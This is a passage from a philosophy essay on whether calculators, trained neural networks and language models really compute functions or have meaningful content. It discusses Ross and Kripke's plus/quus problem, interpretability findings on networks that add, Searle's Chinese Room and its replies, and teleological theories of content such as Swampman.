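Richard Wein (2013), in *Purity of Form and Function*, rejects the demand for determinacy itself. He thinks that physical processes below the level of consciousness produce the words and answers we observe, and that these processes need not embody a mathematical function in any purer sense. Whether we call the result "real" or "simulated" addition is a choice of words. He adds that a calculator that can't handle numbers large enough for plus and quus to differ realises both functions equally well, and that this is harmless. The facts of arithmetic are exact, but it doesn't follow that people reach them by equally exact thinking.

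Robert Pasnau made a related criticism of Thomas Aquinas, that Aquinas confused what a thought is about with what the thought is like. A thought about a red car, for example, is not red. Feser replies that Ross does not make this mistake, because Ross claims separately that thought itself is determinate. That makes the argument valid, but the separate claim needs its own support. The charge of self-refutation supports only part of it, because the charge works only against someone who says that no thought has a definite content. A materialist can agree that Hilda means plus and think that something physical makes this so. The argument against that materialist depends entirely on the claim that nothing physical could.

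### What could make it addition

The calculator's dispositions, meaning what it would do if someone pressed certain keys, are an obvious candidate for what settles which function it computes. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and a calculator may be disposed to show 125 for 68 + 57 even if nobody has ever entered that sum. An anonymous blog post, *More on the Ross/Feser argument* (2013), criticizes Ross for treating the calculator as a black box and never considering looking inside. A machine built to compute quus would need some part that checks whether a number has reached 57. If an engineer finds no such part, or anything else that does the same job, the machine will not start answering 5 when a number reaches 57.

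Ross anticipated this and said that describing a machine's inner mechanisms in more detail makes no difference. That seems wrong for inputs the machine can accept. Leaving aside chance events, the machine's structure and the laws of physics determine what it would display for each such input, even if nobody ever enters it.

Even so, a calculator's dispositions don't single out addition as the function it computes. The calculator is disposed to show an error sign above its limit, and the one with the worn contact is disposed to show 13 for 7 + 5. A full list of a machine's dispositions describes a finite function that includes its limits and faults. To call the machine an adder, we have to idealise by ignoring the faults and imagining more memory. Kripke objected that this assumes the answer, since we have to imagine adding memory without changing which function the machine computes. He also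 pointed out that nobody knows how a person with a vastly enlarged brain would answer an enormous sum, since she might go mad.

The objection is stronger for brains than for adding circuits. A simple adding circuit consists of identical units, one for each column of digits. Each unit takes two digits and a carry, and produces a digit and a new carry. We can extend the circuit to longer numbers by attaching more of these units, and a chain of any length will give correct sums. To extend it into a quus machine, we would have to add a different kind of part. This is a good physical reason to describe the circuit as an adder, but it doesn't make the other extension logically impossible, which is what Ross requires. Michael Kirchhoff has argued more generally that computational models cannot be literally true of real systems, while Egan defends the opposite view in *Some Physical Systems (Literally)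 Compute*.

Design and learning history provide a standard of error, which dispositions lack. If the maker intended an adder, 13 is a wrong answer. But the sceptic can ask whether the maker meant plus or quus, so design helps only if the maker's thoughts are already determinate. A history of training or natural selection needs no maker with a plan, and it can explain why 13 is an error if the circuit survived because it produced sums. But that history contains only finitely many sums, all of which also fit some quus-like function. Theories that ground content in function have to explain why such a history supports the simpler description.

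Dillard thinks Ross has confused what we can know with what is true. He imagines "schmitosis", a process that matches mitosis for the first 10ⁿ cell divisions and then yields nuclei with different chromosomes. The divisions so far fit both descriptions, but nobody concludes that cells do not undergo mitosis, or that mitosis is immaterial. Feser replies that the comparison fails because Ross's argument concerns meaning, and mitosis has no meaning.

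This reply gives up more of Ross's argument than it seems to, because he applied it to every physical process, including falling bodies, which he said fit some rival function as well as they fit the law of falling bodies. He also distinguished the form of thinking from its content, and mentioned an argument from content only in a footnote, as a parallel case. If the argument is really about content, a machine's workings may settle how it transforms its signals but not what the signals stand for.

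Whether a logic gate, one of the small circuits from which engineers build computers, computes "and" or "or" can depend on what its voltages stand for. Take a gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high voltage stands for "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes "and". If high voltage stands for "false", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same gate computes "or". Physics fixes the pattern of voltages but not what they stand for, so Dillard's own example of logic gates doesn't support his view that there is a plain physical difference between an "and" gate and an "or" gate. John Searle goes further than this argument and holds that computation itself exists only relative to an observer.

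Much of this matters less for whether a calculator's results track the truth than for what they mean. Within its range, the eight-digit calculator's results depend on the arithmetic, whether we describe it as adding or as computing the function that gives 5 once the numbers are too large for the display. The results of the calculator stuck at 714 don't depend on the arithmetic under any description. If Ross's argument is sound, it would show that the working calculator has no beliefs about sums, but not that its results are unconnected to arithmetic.

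### Looking inside networks that learned to add

Researchers have to work backwards from a neural network's trained weights to find out what procedure it has learned for arithmetic. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this for a very small network in their 2023 paper *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network learned addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113). The researchers trained it on about 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. It first memorised those answers and failed on the rest, and it began to answer the others correctly only after much more training.

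Inside the trained network, they found that it represents each number as a position on several circles. For a circle on which each step of one is a turn through the angle w, it combines the positions of a and b using the school formula

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a matching formula for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score close to the sum, over all the circles, of cos(w(a + b − c)). Each w is a whole number of full turns divided by 113. When c is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, every cosine equals 1, and the score is at its highest. A single circle would separate the right answer from some wrong ones only narrowly, but an answer that comes close on one circle does badly on others.

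When the researchers tested this account, they found the predicted waves in the weights and showed that the formula closely approximates what individual neurons do. The network's performance collapsed when they removed the components that the formula uses, but it did as well as before or slightly better when they removed the others. These results rule out the possibility that the network succeeded by storing a table of answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, also from 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks sometimes learn a different procedure for the same task. Two networks can therefore reach identical answers by different procedures, and researchers can tell them apart by examining their internal workings.

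Because this task is finite, anyone can also run all 12,769 questions and check for a quus-like exception. Ross said that it is impossible to supply every case of a pure function, but he meant functions with infinitely many cases. He could add that the network might answer differently if someone repeated the questions tomorrow. Its weights give good reason to expect the same answers, though a hardware fault could still change them. The network would also work in exactly the same way if its 113 symbols stood for compass directions and its task were to combine two turns.

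A large language model is harder to analyze. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) includes a study of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. The researchers built a simplified copy of the network from more interpretable components and traced how those components influenced one another. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other determines that its last digit is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed or replaced some of these components in the model itself, its answers changed broadly as their account predicted. The component for 6 and 9 was also active in text that never mentions addition, such as a citation in which a journal's year depends on its volume number.

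The model uses the same component for sums in different settings, which is evidence of a general procedure. But unlike the column circuit, the procedure has no obvious extension to numbers of any length. An exact last digit and a rough estimate are enough to determine a two-digit sum, but they would leave most of the digits of a thirty-digit sum undetermined. The model may have another method for long sums, or it may agree with addition for short numbers and depart from it for longer ones, as quus does. Researchers can investigate which is true, so examining the inside of the network rules out many rival functions that a record of its answers would not.

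This research cannot rule out all of the alternatives, because each study covers a particular range of inputs and the simplified copy captures only part of what the model does. Even a complete wiring diagram would not satisfy Ross, who distinguishes adding from "following a routine or algorithm" and calls adding a form of understanding. By that standard, a child who carries the one without knowing why is not adding either, even if she reliably gets the right answer.

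## The Chinese Room and the claim that symbol manipulation is not understanding

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people will say he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions this. Schank's programs could give answers of this kind by combining a story with stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. If the man had been pleased with his hamburger and left a large tip, the answer would have been that he ate it, so the answers depended on the story in the right way. The American philosopher John Searle asked whether the machine understood the stories at all.

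### Inside the room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and isn't even sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or from meaningless squiggles. The people outside then do three things:

1. They give him a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules because they identify every symbol by its shape.
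3. They give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to send back.

The people outside the room call the first batch of symbols "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the rules "the program" and the symbols the man sends back "answers", but he doesn't know any of this.

Searle imagines answering questions about stories in two languages. He answers the English questions in the ordinary way and the Chinese ones by following rules for manipulating symbols. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that a reader outside can't distinguish his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. In handling the Chinese, he does exactly what a computer running the program does. The computer has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it understands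 nothing either.

The man works like the string machine that applies modus ponens, except that he can tell us whether following the instructions has taught him what the marks mean.

### What the argument rules out

Searle's target is a thesis he calls strong AI, that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces his case to three lines:

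1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

In 1984 he published a more general version, which uses "syntax" for the form of symbols and "semantics" for their meaning:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
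3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantic content nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

The thought experiment is there to support the premise about syntax and semantics.

Searle denies only that anything could think solely because it runs the right program. He accepts computers as tools for studying the mind. He also thinks a machine can think, because brains are machines and they think. An artificial machine could think too if its builders duplicated the relevant causes, perhaps with a different chemistry. He even allows that a digital computer can think, since he believes that brains run any number of programs under some description. His argument therefore gives little help to Lewis or Ross, who thought that physical causes could never be enough for reasoning. Searle thinks that the physical causes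 in a brain are enough, and that a program leaves them out.

Searle's view, which he later called biological naturalism, is that brains cause mental states much as other biological processes cause lactation or photosynthesis. A computer simulation of photosynthesis doesn't produce sugar, and he sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to produce understanding. But some simulations do produce the real result. If a computer simulates a person adding 7 and 5, it still gets 12. The comparison with sugar therefore helps Searle only if understanding is more like sugar than like a sum, which is what he needs to show. He also doesn't identify which properties of neurons produce understanding, and treats this as a question for science.

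### The systems reply

The most common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the store of symbols, and it may understand Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't know that the Chinese word for hamburger refers to hamburgers.

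This answer assumes that if a man doesn't understand something, nothing inside him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland doubts this. He argues that parts of our brains solve tensor equations that let us catch cricket balls, but that doesn't mean we can solve them ourselves. David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, points out that a full conversation would include questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would express memories and opinions that came from the program, rather than give Searle's height or describe his breakfast. A single program might even answer in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories in each language, and deny in each that it knew the other. If running such a program creates someone who understands, that someone is not the man. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply.

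Searle objects that the systems reply begs the question, because the only reason to say that the system understands is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He also argues that if the system understands, his stomach might too, since it can also be described as processing information and running a program.

Searle's objection that the systems reply begs the question is fair, because the reply gives no independent evidence of understanding. His stomach comparison is weaker, since no description of a stomach's ordinary workings makes it answer questions about stories. But Searle is offering a proof, which depends on inferring "nothing here understands" from "the man does not understand", and the systems reply shows that this inference is invalid. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that the man's rule-following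 could produce an understanding separate from his own. Penrose may be right, but Searle claimed to prove that there is no such understanding, not just that it is implausible.

### Robots and simulated brains

Defenders of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room could not know what a hamburger is. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can see hamburgers and pick them up. In response, Searle imagines the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are just more symbols. Searle adds that the reply's defenders abandon strong AI, because they admit that understanding requires causal relations with the world as well as a program.

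Searle is right that the robot reply abandons strong AI, but his answer does not show that the robot understands nothing. Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that a connection to the world running through a little man in the robot's head may well be the wrong kind, but this doesn't show that every kind is wrong. He admitted that nobody knew which kind was right. The robot reply is therefore incomplete without an account of how symbols get their meaning from connections to the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem.

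The brain-simulator reply proposes a program that copies every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she understands a story. Its defenders ask how the simulation could fail to understand the story if she does. Searle replaces the rulebook with a huge arrangement of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to one of her synapses. The man opens and closes valves as the program directs, and Chinese answers come out. Searle finds it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

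As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument now depends on our finding it obvious that plumbing can't understand, and no longer on the man's report about himself. But neurons look no more capable of understanding than plumbing does. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, and observed that anyone who walked through it would find only parts pushing one another. The same is true of a brain, and Searle believes that brains understand. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland give another reason to distrust the intuition. A man who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light because he is waving it far too slowly, and he would be wrong to conclude that light is not an electromagnetic wave.

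Suppose Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons, and surgeons gradually replace each one with a device that responds to the same signals in the same way. He goes on talking exactly as before. Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in 1980 that on Searle's view Otto would eventually stop meaning anything by his words. Searle can accept this without contradiction, but then whether Otto meant anything would never affect what he said or did. The critics have the stronger argument here, although they have not proved that the pattern of firing is all that matters.

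### Other minds

Another reply is that we judge whether other people understand Chinese by what they say and do, so if a computer passes the same tests, it seems we should say that it understands too. Searle answers that his question is what we attribute to people when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. He argues that we can't be attributing just computation and the right output, because these can occur without the mental state.

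Searle is right to separate understanding from the evidence for it, just as a fever is separate from the thermometer reading that indicates it. However, his claim that computation can occur without the mental state depends on the Chinese Room thought experiment, which relies on an inference that the systems reply puts in doubt.

Searle's view also makes it hard to recognise understanding in anything unfamiliar. He says we attribute mental states to dogs and monkeys because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see they are made of similar stuff to us. He allows that Martians made of different stuff might also have mental states, and calls this an empirical question. But if good conversation isn't enough to show understanding, and nobody knows which causal powers matter, it is unclear how we could answer that question by observation.

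The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related problem that natural selection could not have favoured creatures that understand over creatures that behave identically without understanding. Searle can reasonably reply that selection may have favoured the behaviour, and that brains that understand may have been the only available way to produce it. That would explain why animals understand things, but it would not help us decide whether a machine does.

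### Whether syntax is in the physics

The 1984 argument relies less on the man's report. Symbols on paper have no meaning by themselves, but a running program is also a physical process. In David Chalmers's parody of the argument, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Daniel Dennett similarly observes that a program lying on a shelf can't even add. The 1984 conclusion is true of programs as abstract instructions, but strong AI is a claim about machines that run them.

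Searle had already answered that the same program can run on water pipes, or on a computer built from stones and toilet paper, so he thought the other causal properties of a particular machine were irrelevant to the program. This argument rules out properties such as voltage, but not the pattern of cause and effect that all these machines must share to run the program. Chalmers thinks the right pattern is enough for a mind. His cake parody doesn't show this, because a cake also needs flour, and Searle thinks minds need the right ingredients too.

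Searle later argued that even the pattern of symbols is not intrinsic to the machine. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that the Chinese Room showed "semantics is not intrinsic to syntax", and his new point was that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". In his view, a voltage is a 0 or a 1 only because somebody treats it as one. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) distinguishes the earlier claim, that a machine's symbols do not settle their own meaning, from the later one, which questions whether the machine really has symbols at all.

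In Searle's best-known illustration, which White quotes, the wall behind Searle is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall matches the program's structure. Suppose a computer running WordStar passes through states A, B and C while someone types. The molecules in the wall also pass through a series of arrangements during that time. If we label the first three arrangements A, B and C, the wall appears to have run the same program.

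Chalmers replies that running a program requires more than a matching sequence of states, because the program also determines what would have happened if the typist had pressed a different key. The machine must have parts whose states correspond to the program's states, and these parts must affect one another as the program requires, even for inputs that nobody enters. An ordinary computer meets this condition, but the wall does not, because its labels record only what did happen and nothing in it corresponds to the keys. This seems a good answer to the example. Like Nozick's conditions for tracking the truth, it depends on what would happen in circumstances that did not occur.

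Preston points out that Searle considered a second argument more fundamental. Searle thought a stricter definition of computation would not help, because what counts as syntax always depends on an observer. The logic gate that can count as either "and" or "or" partly supports him, because we supply the labels. But the pattern of its voltages is the same whoever is looking, and Chalmers needs only that pattern. Searle's claim also creates a problem for the Chinese Room, where he argued that the computer understands no more than the man because both run the same program. If whether something runs a program depends on an observer, the man and the computer may have nothing in common that would justify the comparison.

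### Content and consciousness

In 2010 Searle wrote that the Chinese Room had shown that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that the 1980 argument, which was about understanding, does not directly support this claim. The link comes from the connection principle, which Searle defended in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. Under this principle, a state has original intentionality only if it is conscious or could in principle become conscious.

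Searle's argument starts from the fact that we think about things under particular descriptions. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O. The same glass would satisfy both desires, so Searle thinks that neither her behaviour nor a list of her neurons' firings can settle which desire she has. He holds that in conscious thought the description is present to the thinker, and that an unconscious belief can therefore have one only because it could give rise to a conscious thought. Under this principle, a sleeping person can believe that Paris is in France, since she could wake up and think so.

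Theories of phenomenal intentionality similarly hold that original content comes from what it is like to have an experience. Terry Horgan argued in 2013 that this is the real lesson of the Chinese Room. On this view, a machine without experience has no beliefs of its own, however well it answers. The view fits the man's situation, because understanding an English sentence feels different from looking at squiggles.

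It is less clear that the feeling determines what a person means. Kripke's sceptic argued that no sensation distinguishes someone who means plus from someone who means quus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another case. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer 12, but your experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If experience determined what you understood, you would have misunderstood the question, even though you answered it correctly by a process that worked on 5 and 7 throughout.

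Some states that can never become conscious also seem to have content. The visual system estimates how far away things are partly by comparing the images in the two eyes, and nobody can become aware of making the comparison. Psychologists explain some illusions as wrong estimates of distance, which treats the visual system's states as able to misrepresent. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but many can point to a light there far more accurately than they could by guessing.

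Searle would reply that unconscious visual processes only behave as if they had content. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) quotes a passage in which he compares attributing content to such processes to calling a dry lawn thirsty. But we can explain why a lawn turns brown without mentioning thirst, while it is much harder to explain why an illusion makes an object look nearer rather than farther without mentioning distance. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can say instead that unconscious states get their content from the conscious experiences they help to produce. That fits the evidence from vision better, but it makes derived content an ordinary part of psychology, so calling a machine's content derived would not rule out its helping to explain what the machine does.

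### From the rulebook to the trained network

Schank's team wrote his programs' information about restaurants by hand, whereas a language model acquires its weights in training. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, add that nothing in these models' design or training explicitly encourages them to use symbols, although symbolic representations appear to have emerged anyway. Around 1990, the Churchlands and Andy Clark relied on a similar difference when they agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's but thought that neural networks might succeed where such programs failed.

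Searle's argument doesn't depend on how a program was produced, and he applied it to every program. A man with enough paper could do a language model's arithmetic by hand. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one operation a second, the man would spend more than six thousand years on the first token of his answer, and he still wouldn't be able to read it. Dennett thinks this slowness matters, because a creature that thought so slowly could not cope with its surroundings. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and he seems right about understanding, since the existence of beings who thought a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we understand nothing. The argument therefore applies just as well to a trained network as to a rulebook, and so does the objection that the whole system might understand even if the man doesn't.

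A model's statements about itself can't replace the man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that in 2024 ChatGPT answered that it understood English words, and minutes later that it lacked genuine comprehension. Its training included a lot of human writing about understanding, so it could have produced either answer whether or not it understood anything.

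Keller and Eisenmann reject the claim that language models merely memorise patterns in their training data. Searle's argument doesn't depend on that claim, but his thought experiment may be more persuasive to readers who picture the rulebook as a phrase book. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that the rulebook couldn't be a phrase book. Someone outside the room can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers, and no finite book could list every answer, so the book must contain a method of multiplying. Even a finite list could be too long to write. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of a hundred words, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

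Choi then argues that syntax is sufficient for semantics wherever we can specify which outputs are correct. He holds that meaning in such a domain is a selection and ordering of functions that produces correct outputs. This would refute Searle's premise for those domains, but only if one accepts this account of meaning. Searle granted from the start that the room's answers were correct. Correct outputs can also fit more than one meaning, as in the small network that adds modulo 113.

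Cappelen and Dever think philosophers should ignore the Chinese Room. Hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT and judge that it understands their questions, and Cappelen and Dever give these judgements far more weight than a few theorists' reactions to a strange story. This is a poor reply to Searle, because he stipulated that the people outside the room would be fully satisfied with its answers. The number of satisfied users can't show that satisfying them is enough for understanding.

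Cappelen and Dever have a better reply to the charge that ChatGPT has only derived intentionality. They quote Emma Borg, who argued in 2025 that language models produce meaningful text but lack original intentionality, since they are neither agents nor conscious. She adds that if thinking requires original intentionality, it may make no sense to say that language models think. Cappelen and Dever ask whether human beliefs are any different. Their example is Alex, who believes that quarks come in three colours. She can think this only because she learned words that already had a meaning. Even her beliefs from sight depend on a visual system shaped by evolution. If content that comes from outside is merely derived, much of hers is too, and she still has beliefs. If her content counts as original anyway, they see no reason to deny that ChatGPT's does. They consider the objection that Alex is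 different because she could choose to mean something else by her words, and reply that ChatGPT can also adopt a new meaning for a word on request.

This shows that learning from other people's words does not by itself prevent a system from having beliefs. But it does not distinguish content that originally came from outside a system from content that still depends on outside interpreters. The word "Paris" on a signpost depends on people who continue to read it as a name. Alex's belief came partly from other people, but it would still be about quarks if everyone else forgot the word. Evolution also had no meaning in mind to give her visual system, because evolution has no mind. If everyone stopped reading ChatGPT's output, the word "quark" on a screen would lose its meaning, as "Paris" would if people stopped reading it as a name. Whether the activations that produced "quark" would still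 be about quarks depends on whether a physical state can acquire content without anyone to interpret it.

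## The view that a mechanism's states gain content from their function

Smoke carries information about fire even if no one is there to interpret it. Naturalistic theories of content try to explain aboutness in terms of physical relations like this one. One argument against them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* credits mainly to Roderick Chisholm, is that a physical relation can hold only between things that exist. Water can't stream down a hill that isn't there, but a child can love Santa Claus, so her love can't be a physical relation between her and Santa. Naturalists can reply that people build thoughts about unreal things out of thoughts about real ones, as someone might combine the ideas of a horse and a horn to think of a unicorn. They therefore tend to begin with very simple states, and their favourite example is a state in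 a frog's brain.

### The frog and the disjunction problem

On the crudest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so it can never be wrong. A frog, for example, shoots out its tongue when something small, dark and moving passes in front of it. Flies cause a state in its brain, R, which triggers the tongue, so on this theory R means "fly". But if bees occasionally cause R too, then R means "fly or bee", and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. Any other apparent error would widen R's content in the same way.

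Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It arises even when nobody has made a mistake. If a friend's talk about his childhood dog reminds you of your cat, the crude theory implies that your thought of a cat means "cat or talk of dogs".

### Dretske on information

The American philosopher Fred Dretske defined information strictly. A state R indicates a condition C if, given certain background conditions, the probability of C when R occurs is exactly 1. A doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if it rings only when a person presses it. In one of his examples, squirrels begin to ring doorbells after people start making them out of nuts, so a ring no longer indicates that a person is at the door.

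Indication alone doesn't allow for error, because if R can occur without C, it doesn't indicate C. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A fuel gauge with a stuck needle doesn't indicate the fuel level, but it still has the function of doing so. Similarly, if evolution connected R to the frog's tongue because R indicated flies, R misrepresents when a bee triggers it.

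Dretske saw a difficulty with this. Some bacteria on the ocean floor contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards oxygen-free sediment. Someone with a bar magnet can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The bacteria's magnets have then misrepresented if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Both descriptions of their function fit, since the magnets guide the bacteria to the sediment by aligning with the field.

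Dretske answered that a creature's state has determinate content only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of cues covers everything the state responds to. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, when the list is complete. The objection seems to apply equally to a language model once its makers stop adjusting its weights.

### Fodor on asymmetric dependence

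Fodor wanted to distinguish right causes from wrong ones without relying on evolution or learning. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain his theory with the concept of a zebra. A painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but it would not if zebras didn't also cause that thought. Zebras would still cause it even if painted mules did not. Fodor held that a concept refers to the cause that the others depend on and that does not depend on them.

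On this theory, the frog's R means "fly" if bees trigger R only because flies do. This is doubtful, because flies and bees both trigger R by looking small, dark and moving, and neither link seems to depend on the other. Both seem to depend on the link between R and small, dark, moving things. If so, R represents small, dark, moving things, and the frog makes no error when it snaps at a bee. There would be an error if an electrode triggered R in an empty tank.

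*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* criticises Fodor for relying on hypothetical cases that satisfy his conditions. It argues that what matters is whether the laws governing real thinkers' symbols show the asymmetry his theory requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Fodor's laws concern an "intact" perceiver, which presumably means one whose senses and thinking work properly. If so, his theory also needs a notion of function.

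### Millikan and Neander on what selection favoured

In teleosemantics, a thing's function depends on its history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped past animals survive, which explains why animals have hearts now. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that can no longer pump is malfunctioning. This standard of success does not depend on anyone's intentions.

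Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory bases a state's content on how the state has helped the system that uses it, which she calls the state's consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. The slap means danger because past dives helped beavers when there was danger to escape. There can be many false alarms, as long as true ones were frequent enough to be useful, so Millikan doesn't need Dretske's probability of 1. The consumer of R is the frog's prey-catching system, which helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped. R therefore means "frog food", and it misrepresents if a pellet sets it off. If a bee sets it off, R misrepresents only if frogs can't live on bees.

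Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. Selection favoured frogs whose vision responded to small, dark, moving things, not to nutrients, which a frog's eye can't detect. On her theory, R therefore represents small, dark, moving things. A frog that snaps at a bee has represented it correctly, but a frog with damage to part of its brain misrepresents an experimenter's hand when it tries to catch it.

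Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. Those kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", although a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would join a crowd of snorf around a red flag. On Neander's theory the state means "red", which is the more natural answer. Millikan replies that states must be able to represent properties that don't cause them, since otherwise a tortoise could not represent anything as food.

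### Shea on structures that a system exploits

A map represents a region because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory applies this idea to internal states. But matching structures are everywhere. Searle argued that even his wall has the structure of the word processor WordStar. Millière and Buckner explain that, on Shea's view, a match matters only if the system exploits it, meaning that the system's success at a task depends on the match.

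Suppose the frog has a row of cells, each of which responds to prey in a different direction, and the order of the cells matches the order of the directions. If the frog uses this order to aim its tongue, it exploits the match. When a fly is on the left but a cell for the right is active, the tongue misses, and the mismatch explains the miss. This accounts for errors about where the prey is, but it doesn't settle whether the cells represent the prey as a fly or just as something small and dark. Goldstein and Levinstein point out more generally that several sets of things can share one structure, as with the circles in the network that adds modulo 113, so another condition is needed to fix what a state refers to.

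### Whether history settles one function

The theories disagree about what the frog's state represents, and critics think this is because the frog's history does not settle it. Fodor argued that if all the flies in the frog's habitat, and nothing else, were small, dark and moving, then snapping at flies was as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. The usual reply is that selection favours a trait because of particular effects. For example, the heart's pumping and thumping always occurred together, but only the pumping explains why hearts spread.

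This reply deals with mere side effects, but not with a chain of useful ones. In Neander's example, a gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, so its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then reach higher ground, where it finds richer pasture and becomes healthier. Every step helped the gene to spread. Likewise, the frog's detector spread because it responded to small, dark, moving things and because this got the frog fed. Nicholas Agar accepts both explanations and takes the content to be "small, dark, moving food". Others worry that Millikan's theory makes the content absurdly specific, since past frogs benefited only if the fly was not infected and no crow was waiting to eat them.

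Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that existing accounts do not solve the problem, and offers a version of teleosemantics based on explanation. Frances Egan is more pessimistic, saying in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* that no current informational or teleological theory picks out content as precise as we assume mental representations have.

Ross's argument about addition raises a similar problem, because an adding circuit's finite history of correct sums also fits some quus-like function. A naturalist can reply that the exception in quus never helped the circuit survive, but neither did correct answers to sums that nobody had entered. The naturalist probably has to combine history with facts about how the mechanism works, such as the circuit's repeating structure.

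### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, creating a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. This Swampman walks and talks just as Davidson would, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped him. If content depends on functions that come from such a history, he has no beliefs, at least at first. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of naturalist philosophers, in which this case was the most important factor keeping them from accepting teleosemantics.

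Defenders can answer that they are offering a theory of what content really is, comparable to the chemical theory of what water is. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had different molecules would not be water, whatever our first reaction to it. Lalor (1998) proposes a compromise in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*. Swampman's states can come to have content, but content must rest on structures whose continued presence has the kind of causal explanation that gives them a function.

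Swampman also revives Reppert's problem about mental causation. If he behaves exactly like Davidson although his states have no content, then content seems to make no more difference to behaviour than the baseball's history made to the window. Dretske can reply that content explains why the mechanism exists, since evolution wired R to the tongue because of R's connection with flies. This gives content a role in explaining behaviour. But it explains only why R triggers the tongue in general, whereas Reppert wanted the content of a premise to matter when someone draws a particular conclusion.

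A random number generator could, by chance, produce the weights of a trained language model. The result would answer every prompt as the trained model does, but on these theories its states would have no functions and so no content. The states of an ordinary copy of the trained model would have both, because the copy has its weights as a result of what they did in the original's training, just as a frog has its detector as a result of what its ancestors' detectors did.

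### Testing for representations in a network

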